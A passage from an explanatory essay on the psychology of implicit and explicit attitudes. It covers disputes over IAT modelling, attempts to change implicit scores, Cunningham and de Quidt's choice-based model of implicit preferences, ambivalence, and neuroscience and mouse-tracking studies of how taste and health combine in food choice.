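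The difference comes from how each model treats the overlap between the two IATs. Evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure contribute little to the implicit variable in the published model (their loadings, or correlations with it, are .08 and .25), so the variable is mostly what the two IATs have in common. In that model, all of this overlap counts as implicit attitudes. But the two tasks are nearly identical, so someone who is bad at switching between sorting rules will probably get distorted scores on both.

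A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the two IATs correlate at .40 with each other and at .26 with the explicit variable:

- If the whole .40 comes from implicit attitudes, each IAT correlates at √.40, or .63, with the implicit variable. The implicit and explicit variables then correlate at .26 / .63, or .41.
- If only .12 comes from implicit attitudes and the rest from method, each IAT correlates at √.12, or .35, with the implicit variable. The implicit and explicit variables then correlate at .26 / .35, or .74.

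The data don't directly determine how to divide the overlap. When Schimmack let the two IATs share method variance in the published model, it no longer had a unique solution without another assumption. He assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure are equally valid, because they predict behaviour about equally well. The procedure's correlations with the four behavioural measures were .06, .19, .04 and .12, slightly higher than the IAT's on three of the four. This gives the assumption some support, because if the IAT were a much better measure of an attitude that drives behaviour, it should have predicted behaviour better. But some people might deliberately rate the pictures in the affect misattribution procedure, in which case it could predict behaviour through their explicit attitudes.

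Schimmack's objection to the published model is stronger than his case for .74. The collaborators let two self-report measures share additional variance, and it is hard to see why two IATs shouldn't. Their decision also revives an older dispute about method variance. According to Replication Index's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020), Vianello and Bar-Anan assumed a single method factor for all indirect measures, while Schimmack let tasks about the same topic share additional method variance. Even so, his estimate of .74 has a 95% confidence interval of .56 to .92, which excludes 1, so under his model the two attitudes are still not quite the same.

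Feraco's reanalysis adds a general racial attitude that influences both the implicit and explicit variables. In this model, implicit attitudes have no clear effect of their own (.09, p = .23), while explicit attitudes have a large one (.60). But the model in his published code estimates eight quantities from the six variances and covariances of three latent variables, so many other divisions between general and separate effects would fit equally well. The data therefore can't establish either that implicit attitudes have no separate effect or that the effect is 2.5%.

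Schimmack says he emailed Axt about the reanalysis in December 2025 and got no response, and that the journal's editor declined to correct the paper. The collaborators don't appear to have replied publicly.

### Changing the score

Even a perfect model of these correlations couldn't show that implicit attitudes cause behaviour. People who grow up in a segregated town might acquire both a certain IAT score and a habit of avoiding Black strangers, without either causing the other. Experiments can test for causation by changing implicit attitudes and observing what people do afterwards.

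In a 2019 meta-analysis, Forscher, Lai and others combined 492 studies of procedures for changing scores on indirect measures, with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed these scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but their effects on behaviour were trivial. The team also tested for *mediation*, which means that a procedure changes behaviour by changing the implicit attitude. If this happened, larger changes in implicit scores should have gone with larger changes in behaviour, but they did not.

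One explanation is that implicit attitudes don't influence behaviour. Machery comes close to this in the Daily Nous guest post *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*, where he argues that there is no evidence that whatever indirect measures capture has any causal effect on behaviour.

The procedures may also have changed people's scores without changing their attitudes. In Forscher's meta-analysis, tasks that tired or distracted people were among the most effective at changing scores, and these could easily affect how someone sorts words without affecting what they like. Case Western Reserve University describes an analysis of IATs on 39 topics, taken by 115,601 people, that separated how easily people made each decision from how cautious they were (how much speed they gave up for accuracy). Caution explained significantly more of the variation in scores than ease did. A procedure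 that made people equally careful under both pairings could therefore reduce their scores without changing their behaviour. But caution also best predicted the biases people reported, so it can't be only a product of how the test measures attitudes.

A third possibility is that the effects on behaviour were too small to detect. In the published model of the 2026 data, a one standard deviation difference in implicit attitudes is associated with a difference of about 0.16 in discrimination. If this association were entirely causal, a procedure that shifted implicit attitudes by 0.3 would change discrimination by about 0.05. An experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this change, and more if its measure of behaviour were unreliable. Forscher's result is good evidence that brief procedures don't change behaviour much, but weaker evidence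 against a small causal effect, and we can infer little from it about an attitude that someone has practised for twenty years.

### People or situations

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed a more radical explanation, the *bias of crowds*, in 2017. They argue that a score on an indirect measure mostly reflects which associations the situation brings to mind, and that bias is more a property of places than of people. In the same way, whether a spectator is standing during a stadium wave depends mostly on where the wave has reached. This would explain why individual scores fluctuate and predict behaviour poorly, even though the average scores of cities or regions are stable and correlate with racial disparities there. It would also explain Forscher's result, since people who leave the laboratory return to the surroundings that produced their usual scores.

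In 2019, Vuletich and Payne analysed data from an experiment on 18 university campuses. Students' IAT scores changed after brief interventions, but within days the scores drifted back towards the average for each student's campus rather than the student's own earlier score. Average scores were higher on campuses with Confederate monuments and less diverse faculties.

Connor and Evers replied in 2020 that an ordinary individual attitude, measured with a lot of noise, would produce the same patterns. Suppose only 2% of the variation in scores is between cities, and researchers test 1,000 people in each. Averaging cancels nearly all of the individual noise, and about 95% of the variation between the city averages is real (.02 / (.02 + .98/1,000)). City averages would then be very stable even if no one's score depended on the situation. Noise would also make a student's score a poor predictor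 of that student's score a few days later, so the campus average could easily predict it better.

This reply removes most of the need for the bias of crowds as an explanation, but it doesn't show that situations are unimportant. Studies that tested the same people repeatedly suggest that both the person and the situation matter. The medical students' IAT scores still correlated with their earlier scores after six years, which is hard to explain unless people differ in some lasting way. But scores were much more stable in the study that showed the faces against a consistent background, so the setting also affects them.

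If a man who is trying to eat less meat gets an IAT score in favour of burgers, the score could reflect a lasting taste or a temporary influence, such as the smell from the canteen downstairs. To find out which, researchers would have to test him many times in different places and check whether his lunches follow his score on the day, his average score, or only what he says he wants. Existing studies mostly compare different people who each took the test once.

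## How choices alone can reveal two conflicting preferences

The evidence for separate implicit attitudes depends on indirect measures, and researchers disagree about what those measures capture. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) instead look for conflicting preferences in ordinary choices, without reaction times or questionnaires.

Suppose a manager chooses between pairs of job applicants. Each applicant is a man or a woman and has either an MBA or a PhD. When both have the same degree, the manager picks the woman. When their degrees differ, the manager picks the man. This gives four choices:

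- the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA
- the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD
- the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD
- the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA

The fourth choice leads back to the first applicant, so the choices form a cycle and no single utility function over the four applicants can reproduce them. A preference for one degree doesn't explain the cycle, because the manager hires a man with an MBA over a woman with a PhD in the second choice, and a man with a PhD over a woman with an MBA in the fourth. The manager seems to favour women when gender is the only difference and men when the degrees differ too.

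### The model

Cunningham and de Quidt let the utility of an option depend on what the manager is comparing it with:

utility = explicit value + the sum over attributes of (attribute × direction of implicit preference × influence)

Each attribute is either +1 or −1. If men are +1 and women are −1, the direction is +1 when the implicit preference is for men, −1 when it is for women, and 0 when there is none. An applicant's explicit value is the same in every comparison, but the influence of the implicit preference can change.

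Suppose the explicit value is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, the degrees don't matter, and the manager implicitly prefers men.

| Comparison | Influence | Woman's utility | Man's utility | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same degree | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Woman |
| Different degrees | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Man |

The influence is larger in the second row because of the *dilution* assumption, under which an implicit preference about an attribute has at least as much influence, and usually more, when other attributes also differ. When a woman with a Harvard PhD is compared with a man, an implicit preference for men has the least influence if he also has a Harvard PhD, more if he has a Harvard MBA, and still more if he has a Yale MBA. The assumption doesn't determine whether the preference has more influence against a man with a Harvard MBA or a man with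 a Yale PhD, because the first differs from her in degree and the second in university. For choices, the model also assumes that influence depends only on which attributes differ, so it is the same when both applicants have MBAs as when both have PhDs.

In this model, an *implicit preference* is one that dilution makes more influential. The definition doesn't involve speed or awareness, so an implicit preference isn't necessarily an implicit attitude.

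People can have an implicit preference without showing a cycle. In the example, the manager switches to the man only if the influence exceeds 1. If it rose from 0.5 to just 0.9, the manager would choose the woman every time. Strong feelings about the degrees can also hide the implicit preference. Suppose a PhD adds 1.5 to an applicant's explicit value and an MBA subtracts 1.5. The woman with a PhD then beats the man with an MBA by 0.5 to −0.5, even with an influence of 2. All four choices fit an ordinary ranking: the woman with a PhD, the man with a PhD, the woman with an MBA, the man with an MBA. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore recommend using options that people find about equally attractive.

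### What would refute the model

The paper's main theorem states exactly which choices fit the model. Choices without a cycle always fit, because an ordinary utility function is the special case with no implicit preferences. If there is a cycle, we can test any proposed set of implicit preferences against it. For example, the proposal might be that the manager has an implicit preference for men and none about degrees. The choices rule this out if, in some cycle or combination of cycles, each win for men can be paired with a loss where the influence was at least as strong. If the proposal includes implicit preferences about several attributes, such a pairing must exist for all of them at once. The model is false if the choices rule out every possible set of implicit preferences.

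A cycle in which each pair differs in only one respect would refute the model. Suppose the manager prefers a woman with a PhD to a man with a PhD, that man to a man with an MBA, that man to a woman with an MBA, and that woman to the woman with a PhD. The manager chooses the woman when both applicants have PhDs but the man when both have MBAs. Any implicit preference about gender would have the same influence on both choices, so it cancels out around the cycle, as does any implicit preference about degrees. The model also fails if one four-choice cycle reveals an implicit preference for men and another reveals one for women, since each attribute can have only one direction. It is therefore much easier to refute than the meta-cognitive model, which can fit almost any pair of scores.

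A three-choice cycle is less informative than a four-choice one. If the manager prefers a woman with an MBA to a woman with a PhD, the woman with a PhD to a man with a PhD, and the man with a PhD to the woman with an MBA, the implicit preference could be for men, for PhDs or for both.

Several other theories of inconsistent choice don't easily explain the four-choice cycle. In some, the weight on an attribute depends on how much it varies among the options. But every pair in the cycle contains one man and one woman, so the weight on gender shouldn't change. Other theories assume that people pay less attention to each attribute when a choice is complicated. This could make the manager care less about gender when the degrees differ, but it wouldn't normally turn a preference for women into one for men. The manager might also prefer women but think that whatever degree a man has must be the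 better one. Cunningham and de Quidt consider this implausible, and it does seem unlikely for familiar degrees.

### Rules, reputation and gut feelings

Cunningham and de Quidt describe three psychological processes that could produce an implicit preference for men.

The manager might prefer men but have to follow a rule to favor women when all else is equal. The Norwegian School of Economics, for example, routinely says in its job advertisements that it will prefer female applicants if qualifications are equal. Once the degrees differ, the rule no longer applies and the manager hires the man.

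The manager might instead prefer men but want to look like someone who doesn't. Anyone who sees the manager choose a man over an equally qualified woman will draw conclusions about their views on gender. If the candidates' degrees also differ, the degrees might explain the choice, so it hurts the manager's reputation less. The observer could also be the manager's future self.

In the third process, the manager has a good feeling about men but consciously believes that gender is irrelevant. The manager is conscious only of an overall feeling about each applicant and has to work out how much of it to discount. If the applicants differ only in gender, the manager can attribute the whole difference in feeling to gender and ignore it, so the implicit preference has no influence. If their degrees differ too, and the manager is equally unsure how much each attribute affects the feeling, the manager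 discounts only half of the effect of gender. With three such differences, the manager discounts a third.

Choices between two options can't distinguish these processes, because all three lead to the same formula, with an influence that grows as more attributes differ. The proofs need extra assumptions, such as, for the third process, that the conscious mind wants to correct a feeling about only one attribute, unless there are just two attributes. Larger sets of options might help, because a third applicant would give the conscious mind another feeling to learn from, whoever got the job, whereas an observer learns from whom the manager hires and rejects. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, suggests looking at how earlier choices affect later ones. Having already hired a man with an MBA over a woman with a PhD would matter to a manager who is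 protecting a reputation, but not to one who is only trying to correct a feeling.

The three processes imply different things about how many objectives the manager has. A manager who follows a rule may have just one objective, hiring men, which the rule prevents them from pursuing. A manager who cares about reputation has two. A manager who fails to correct a feeling may sincerely want to ignore gender and would regard hiring the man as a mistake.

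A defender of the fixed-weight view could remove the cycle as in the example of the polite guest and the last apple, by counting "hiring a man over an equally qualified woman" as a separate outcome. A written rule would be independent evidence that the manager cares about the difference.

### An early experiment and the problem with averages

Psychologists had the idea long before there was a formal model. In 1979, Snyder, Kleck and colleagues had people choose whether to watch a film next to a disabled person or a non-disabled person. When both seats came with the same film, it was hard to avoid the disabled person without appearing prejudiced. When the films differed, people could attribute their choice to the film, and they avoided the disabled person more often.

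The result suggests a hidden preference, but Cunningham and de Quidt point out that it doesn't establish a cycle in anyone's choices. It comes from comparing groups of people, and a group can look inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking can agree with at most three of the four choices in a cycle. So if everyone is consistent, the share of people who agree with each choice, averaged across the four choices, can't exceed 75%. Only a higher average would prove that someone had a cycle, and the average in the 1979 experiment wasn't above 75%. Its results could come from people with different but stable preferences about films and company.

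### Excuses for keeping the money

Testing the same person many times avoids this problem. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) studied whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. Participants first made choices that showed roughly how much money for a charity they valued as much as $10 for themselves. They then chose between sure payments and lotteries, either of which could benefit the charity or themselves. (In one experiment, another participant took the charity's place.) Participants responded to risk in the charity's payment and risk in their own in much the same way when the choice involved no tradeoff between the two. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to risk for the charity and less averse to risk for themselves.

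Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed the choices of 86 participants, each tested with seven different odds of winning. Their test for selfishness combines two three-choice cycles. Suppose a participant prefers a sure sum for the charity to a sure sum for herself, and her own sure sum to her own lottery, but takes her own lottery over the charity's sure sum. An implicit preference for either risk or her own money could explain this cycle. Suppose she also prefers the charity's lottery to its sure sum, but takes her own sure sum over the charity's lottery. An implicit preference for her own money explains both cycles, whereas an implicit preference for risk can't explain the second.

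| Implicit preference | Share of 602 sets of choices | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For their own money | 18.1% | 44 |
| For safe options | 10.3% | 26 |
| For risky options | 4.8% | 13 |

The last column counts people who showed the pattern at least once. For risk, it leaves out eight participants who showed both patterns. Another 39 showed neither.

By this count, 51% of participants had an implicit preference for their own money, only slightly more than random choice would produce. In a simulation where people chose at random, each pattern appeared 8.3% of the time, so about 45% of random choosers would show the selfish pattern at least once in seven independent tries. Repeated patterns are much better evidence. Thirty-three participants (38%) showed the selfish pattern at least twice, compared with about 11% expected from random choice.

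The results for risk are weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for the safe pattern (7.3% to 14.4%) includes the 8.3% expected from random choice. Still, the safe pattern was about twice as common as the risky one, which random choice alone wouldn't explain.

The selfishness result has two other weaknesses. Participants never chose directly between a sure sum for the charity and a sure sum for themselves in the amounts the test needs. Cunningham and de Quidt inferred this choice from the initial one, assuming that someone who prefers $20 for charity to $10 for herself also prefers $10 for charity to $5 for herself. We also can't detect an implicit preference for generosity in the data, so we can't check whether that pattern was rarer. The result gets some support from a separate task in which people could avoid finding out whether a selfish choice would hurt someone else. People with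 the selfish pattern were 17 percentage points more likely to take this option, although with so few participants the difference is only marginally significant.

### Race and welfare payments

The model also applies when people value two options side by side. In a 2013 experiment, Christopher DeSante showed a representative sample of Americans two welfare applications and asked them to divide up to $1,500 between the applicants. Any money left over would go toward reducing the deficit. The applicants were all women, with names that suggested they were Black (Latoya and Keisha) or White (Laurie and Emily).

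Cunningham and de Quidt compared what participants gave to an applicant when the other applicant was White with what they gave when she was Black. Some forms included an assessment of the applicant's work ethic. When it was missing, their estimates imply these average payments:

| Pair | Black applicant | White applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Black, one White | $595 | $551 |
| Both of the same race | $559 | $586 |

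Participants gave Black applicants $44 more than White applicants when they saw one of each race, but gave White applicants $27 more when both applicants they saw were of the same race. This is a shift of $71 in favour of White applicants (p = .02). The shift was $66 when the forms included work ethic (p = .08). This fits an explicit preference for Black applicants, or a wish to appear unprejudiced, combined with an implicit preference for White ones.

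The dilution assumption alone is not enough for this conclusion, because race goes from being a difference between the applicants to something they share. Cunningham and de Quidt also assume that race has more implicit influence when both applicants have the same race. This is plausible, since someone who gives two Black applicants little money could have many reasons, but the experiment doesn't test it. The names may also have suggested social class. Because each participant saw only one pair, the data give an average for the sample and can't identify anyone with conflicting preferences.

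### Hiring for a logic test

Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, designed a hiring experiment around the model. Eighty people took a general knowledge quiz, a word search and a logic test. Another 240 people acted as employers and made nine choices, each time between two of these candidates. Employers saw each candidate's gender and whether the candidate had a certificate for scoring in the top 30% on the quiz or the word search. They could earn €6 for picking the candidate who had done better on the logic test. If they had no real preference, they could take €0.10 to let chance decide.

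The choices had no effect on the candidates, who never learned about them. Employers therefore had no reason to choose men just because they liked them more, so any bias had to come from beliefs about who was better at logic. The women in the experiment had not done worse than the men.

Similar average hiring rates can hide implicit preferences. Employers hired the man 57% of the time when both candidates had the same certificate and 58% of the time when they had different ones, but these averages would also be similar if many employers switched from women to men and just as many switched the other way. Barron and colleagues therefore grouped employers by how they chose between equally qualified candidates. About 26% consistently favoured men and 13% consistently favoured women. When the certificates differed, both groups favoured men to a similar extent. Barron and colleagues estimate that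 4% to 8% of all employers, or roughly 10 to 19 people, discriminated implicitly against women.

Noise could produce part of this pattern. Employers who picked two women by chance would be placed in the group that seemed to favour women. In their other choices, they would probably favour men slightly, like everyone else. So if the grouping were mostly chance, we'd expect the two groups to be similar, as they are. But employers who were indifferent between equally qualified men and women also showed no bias on average when the certificates differed, so the grouping can't be entirely chance. Barron and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which suggest that noise is unlikely to explain the result, and they found further evidence of implicit discrimination in three-choice cycles.

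The experiment doesn't show the full four-choice cycle in any one person. Each employer chose only once between a man and a woman with different certificates. For half of them, the man had the certificate for general knowledge, and for the other half he had the one for the word search. Barron and colleagues gave each employer only one of these choices so that employers wouldn't notice the reversal and guess the purpose of the study. As a result, the finding about employers who favoured women comes from comparing different people within a group of about 31.

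Employers also seem to have adjusted their views of the certificates to fit their choices. Those who hired a man tended to see whichever certificate he had, knowledge or word, as the better guide to logic. This would let someone act on a stereotype about men while believing, or at least claiming, that they chose on qualifications. The conflict in this experiment is therefore probably between wanting to pick the winner and not wanting to seem biased. An implicit preference for men can come from a belief about their abilities, even in someone who doesn't like men more.

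### How much depends on dilution

The manager's four choices show that gender counts differently in two kinds of comparison, but identifying which preference is implicit depends entirely on the dilution assumption. If implicit preferences had less influence when more attributes differed, the same choices would reveal an implicit preference for women.

The assumption is reasonable for options of similar quality, but it has exceptions. A manager who hires a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel Prize reveals more about his views on gender than one who hires a man over a woman with the same PhD, even though more attributes differ. This is another reason to test people with options they find about equally attractive. The assumption can also fail when people have unwanted feelings about several attributes, because adding another difference between the options can make it easier to correct for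 one of those feelings, which could reduce its influence.

Researchers could check the labels by varying time pressure instead of the number of differences. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest that time pressure may also affect the influence of implicit preferences. If the manager chose the man more often when rushed, even over a woman with the same degree, that would be evidence, independent of dilution, of an implicit preference for men.

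## How conflicting evaluations are combined in a decision

A manager with conflicting preferences about men and women still hires one applicant, and a dieter torn between two lunches still eats one. Their choices depend both on their evaluations and on how they combine them. The easiest conflicts to study are the ones people know about and can describe.

### Mixed feelings that look neutral

*Ambivalence* means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time. A single rating scale from bad to good hides it. Someone who both loves and hates a thing will probably choose the middle of the scale, and so will someone who doesn't care about it. Psychologists get round this by asking two questions: how positive a person feels about the good side of something, ignoring the bad, and how negative they feel about the bad side, ignoring the good. They often combine the two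 answers, P and N, with an index named after the psychologist Dale Griffin:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part of the formula is larger when feelings are strong, and the second part subtracts the difference between positive (P) and negative (N) feelings. On scales from 0 to 6, a person with P = N = 3 scores 3 and a person with P = N = 0 scores 0, though the positive and negative feelings balance in both cases. Someone with P = 5 and N = 1 scores −1. When P is larger than N, the formula simplifies to 1.5N − 0.5P, so the score depends mostly on the weaker feeling.

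Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, asked 45 people, most of them students in Germany, about robots and staplers. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80, both a little above the midpoint of 5. But the ambivalence index averaged 4.31 for robots and 2.34 for staplers, and participants reported more inner conflict about robots (5.70 compared with 2.99 on a nine-point scale). The average ratings alone would not have shown these differences. Some of the ambivalence could come from liking some robots and disliking others, because participants rated the bare word "robot", which covers vacuum cleaners as well as weapons.

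Ambivalence shows that one number can't fully describe an attitude, but one number might still be enough to predict choices. Suppose a person's overall evaluation is P − N. It is zero both for someone whose positive and negative feelings each have strength 3 and for someone with no feelings either way. If something in the situation makes the positive side count 20% more and the negative side 20% less, the ambivalent person's evaluation rises to 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, while the indifferent person's stays at zero. On the context-dependent view, ambivalent people's choices should therefore vary more between situations than indifferent people's, which there is no reason to expect on the fixed-weight view.

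### Whether hidden gaps act like mixed feelings

Some psychologists treat a gap between a person's implicit and explicit attitudes as another kind of ambivalence. If so, people with large gaps should act less consistently on their stated attitudes, as an earlier study of alcohol had found. Muschalik, Elfeddali and colleagues tested this with exercise in *Does the discrepancy between implicit and explicit attitudes moderate the relationships* (2019). They gave 340 students a questionnaire and a single-category IAT, standardized both scores, and measured each student's gap as the absolute difference between them. Reported attitudes predicted exercise about equally well whether the gap was large or small.

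The study offers only weak evidence for its conclusion that gaps are bad for exercise. After controlling for other factors, students with larger gaps were slightly less active at the start (p = .05) and a month later (p = .06), but there was no clear relation after three months. Without those controls, the correlation between gap size and activity at the start was .01.

The gaps between implicit and explicit attitudes may not indicate conflict. Muschalik and colleagues found an average gap of 1.06, but the two attitudes correlated at only .11. If two sets of standardised scores follow bell curves and correlate at .11, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × .11), or 1.33, and its average size is about 0.8 times that, which is also 1.06. Two unreliable or unrelated measures would produce about the same average gap.

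Windsor-Shellard and Haddock (2014), in *On Feeling Torn About One's Sexuality*, found more of an effect. Among 58 women students who identified as straight, those with larger gaps between their IAT and questionnaire scores took longer to answer questions about their sexuality. This was true only of women who, relative to the other participants, scored as less straight on the questionnaire than on the IAT. The women's average agreement with statements about being attracted to men was 8.60 out of 9, so those with lower scores were departing from what nearly everyone else said. People may take longer to give an answer like that because they are openly unsure, whatever their implicit attitude.

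### Wanting and liking

People can also want something more than they enjoy it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the late 1980s that the brain handles wanting and liking in partly separate ways. They call the pleasure of having something *liking*, and the pull of a reward, or of anything that signals one, *wanting*. A person can feel this pull without believing that the reward would be good.

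The best evidence comes from rodents. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking separately from how hard a rat works for food. Berridge and Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips normally for sugar. Conversely, mice with a mutation that raises dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly without showing more pleasure in it.

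In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. Their wanting had changed even though they had never liked the salty water.

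The evidence from humans is weaker. In a small study of cocaine users, lowering dopamine reduced craving for the drug but not the high it produced. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that act like dopamine, but they may also enjoy these activities more than before. In everyday choices, wanting and liking usually go together, and they are hard to separate with a questionnaire because someone who says how much they want a snack may be predicting how much they will like it. The separation between wanting and liking is convincing for rats and plausible for addiction, but it is mostly an extrapolation for ordinary choices such as what to have for lunch.

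It is also unclear whether this kind of wanting counts as an objective. A smoker might reach for a packet because she has seen one, even though she ranks smoking as worse than not smoking in every respect, including pleasure. A researcher who inferred her preferences from her choices would still conclude that she valued cigarettes. The urge's influence on her choice does not settle whether she should act on it.

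### Taste and health in the brain

Food is a good subject for studying how people combine evaluations, because people can rate its taste and healthiness separately before choosing. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned the brains of 37 dieters while they rated 50 foods for taste and health and then made choices. Each dieter chose between each food and a reference food that he or she had rated neutral on both, answering on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". Afterward, the dieters received the food they had chosen in one randomly selected decision. Nineteen "self-controllers" turned down most foods that they found tasty but unhealthy, while the other 18 dieters chose by taste alone.

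In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline, was higher the more strongly people said yes to a food. It tracked both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) was more active when dieters resisted temptation. Hare and colleagues concluded that everyone has a single value signal in the vmPFC, and that the dlPFC adjusts it to take health into account.

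This challenged a theory by McClure and others that an impatient system and a patient one compete to control behaviour. The theory included the dlPFC in the patient system. If that area had its own value signal, its activity should have tracked the health ratings, but it didn't.

Thirteen years later, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 dieters in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the team used a looser one, which 15 met. Activity in the vmPFC again followed people's choices. It also tracked health in the self-controllers (p = .046) and not in the others, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = .09). The original study hadn't reported a test of that difference. Unlike in 2009, the self-controllers' vmPFC activity didn't track taste.

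The dlPFC result replicated less well. The original analysis had used the spot in each person's dlPFC that responded most strongly. When Scholz and colleagues did the same, they found more activity in successful than in failed self-control, as expected. But the method gave a similar result for white matter, the brain's wiring, which shouldn't respond differently in the two cases. When they averaged over the whole dlPFC, the difference disappeared.

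The vmPFC's response to health is also weaker evidence than it seems about how people combine evaluations. By definition, the self-controllers' choices took account of health, so any area that follows their choices will tend to follow health too, even if another part of the brain combined the evaluations. The single value signal may also be only part of the explanation. According to *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, the vmPFC sometimes keeps tracking taste when a person is trying to choose by something else, and the dlPFC may then do more to represent the value of foods in line with the person's goal. This finding is closer to the theory of two systems than the 2009 result was.

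### Why timing can change a choice

Brain scans are too slow to show in what order people consider taste and health. Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness*, tracked computer mouse movements instead. Their 28 students saw two foods in the top corners of a screen and moved the cursor from the bottom to the one they preferred. The researchers divided each movement into 101 steps and calculated how much the foods' difference in taste and their difference in health each affected the cursor's direction at each step.

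Taste began to affect the movement about 195 ms before health did. In nine of the students, health never had a detectable lasting effect. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* also reports that taste came first by 144 ms in a mouse-tracking study.

A delay this short can matter because of how decisions seem to build up. In models of *evidence accumulation*, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over the other and chooses when it reaches a limit in either direction. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* models food choice in this way, with separate weights for taste and health. *Relative social status alters the synchrony of attribute integration in altruistic decisions* adds a start time, before which the later attribute counts for nothing. For a man choosing between a burger and lentil stew, a simple version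 is:

E(t + 1) = E(t) + wT × T + wH × H × s(t) + noise

E is the evidence for the burger. T is how much tastier he finds it than the stew, H is how much healthier (a negative number here), and wT and wH are the weights he gives to taste and health. The switch s(t) is 0 until health enters the decision and 1 afterwards.

Suppose each step lasts 100 ms, taste adds 2 points per step and health subtracts 3. He takes the burger if E reaches +10 and the stew if it reaches −10. The last column adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points per step. Times are measured from the moment taste enters.

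| When health enters | Choice without noise | Chance of the burger with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With taste | Stew, after 1,000 ms | 2% |
| 200 ms later | Stew, after 1,600 ms | 18% |
| 500 ms later | Burger, after 500 ms | 70% |

The man has the same weights in every row, and they favour the stew. With a delay of 500 ms and no noise, he chooses the burger before health starts to count. Someone who saw only his choices might conclude that he cared more about taste on some days than on others.

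Sullivan and colleagues estimate that timing explains between 13% and 39% of the differences in self-control between their students. The lower figure is safer because the higher one includes the nine students in whom health never had a lasting effect. They were recorded as having the latest possible start time and, as expected, showed little self-control. An attribute with a small weight also takes longer to stand out from the noise, so it can seem to start later than it did. The analysis that corrects for this gives 13%, which is only borderline significant with 28 students (p = .059).

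Newer models use choices and response times to estimate separately when each attribute starts to affect a choice and how much weight it gets. Sullivan and Huettel (2021), in *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation*, fitted such a model to data from 79 young adults. Taste began to affect choices after about 400 ms on average, and health after about twice as long, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *When Choosing Food, Taste Wins Over Health, Study Suggests*. Duke Today's *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has Hidden Advantage* (2021) reports that people who took longer tended to choose healthier snacks. The model predicts this pattern, but it might also arise because people who care more about health take longer to choose.

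In *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020) applied a similar model to four experiments. They expected attributes with more weight to enter the decision earlier, but the correlation was only modest. They could separate the processes that set the weights from those that set the timing by changing what people attended to or by altering brain activity directly.

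It is less clear what would make people consider health earlier when choosing food. *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices* describes mixed evidence on whether drawing their attention to health helps. A reanalysis by Maier's team suggests that it does, but Sullivan and Huettel found no such effect. Time pressure probably puts health at a greater disadvantage. When people choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, they start to consider the amounts before the waiting times, and *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* reports that this gap grew under time pressure.

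Timing might also explain some of the disagreement between implicit and explicit attitudes. A man who takes about 700 ms to sort a picture of a burger on an IAT may have time to react to its taste but not to think about his health. A questionnaire gives him time for both, so he could have a single set of weights and still get opposite results on the two measures. The food experiments didn't include an IAT, so this remains a guess.

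Changing a person's evaluations doesn't always change their choices, at least not detectably. In *Affective and reflective attitudes toward vegetarian food consumption*, Daiss and Jansen (2025) had 128 students read a text about either the environmental harm of meat or identity fraud. Those who read about meat had more favourable implicit and explicit attitudes to vegetarian food. But when they picked 20 products in an online supermarket, they didn't choose significantly less meat. In an accumulation model, a slightly better opinion of vegetarian food would change only the choices that were already close. The effects on attitudes also shrank when the researchers took gender into account, so the text may have changed attitudes less than it seemed to.

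### One scale of value or many comparisons

The accumulation equation adds taste and health, which makes sense only if they are on the same scale. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain has a common scale, because people can choose between things as different as food and money. They cited brain-imaging studies in which activity in the vmPFC rose with the value of many kinds of reward. Bartra, McGuire and Kable's 2013 meta-analysis of 206 imaging studies also found that the vmPFC responds to both money and rewards such as food. *Food Decision-Making*, a review, describes the findings for food and non-food items as consistent.

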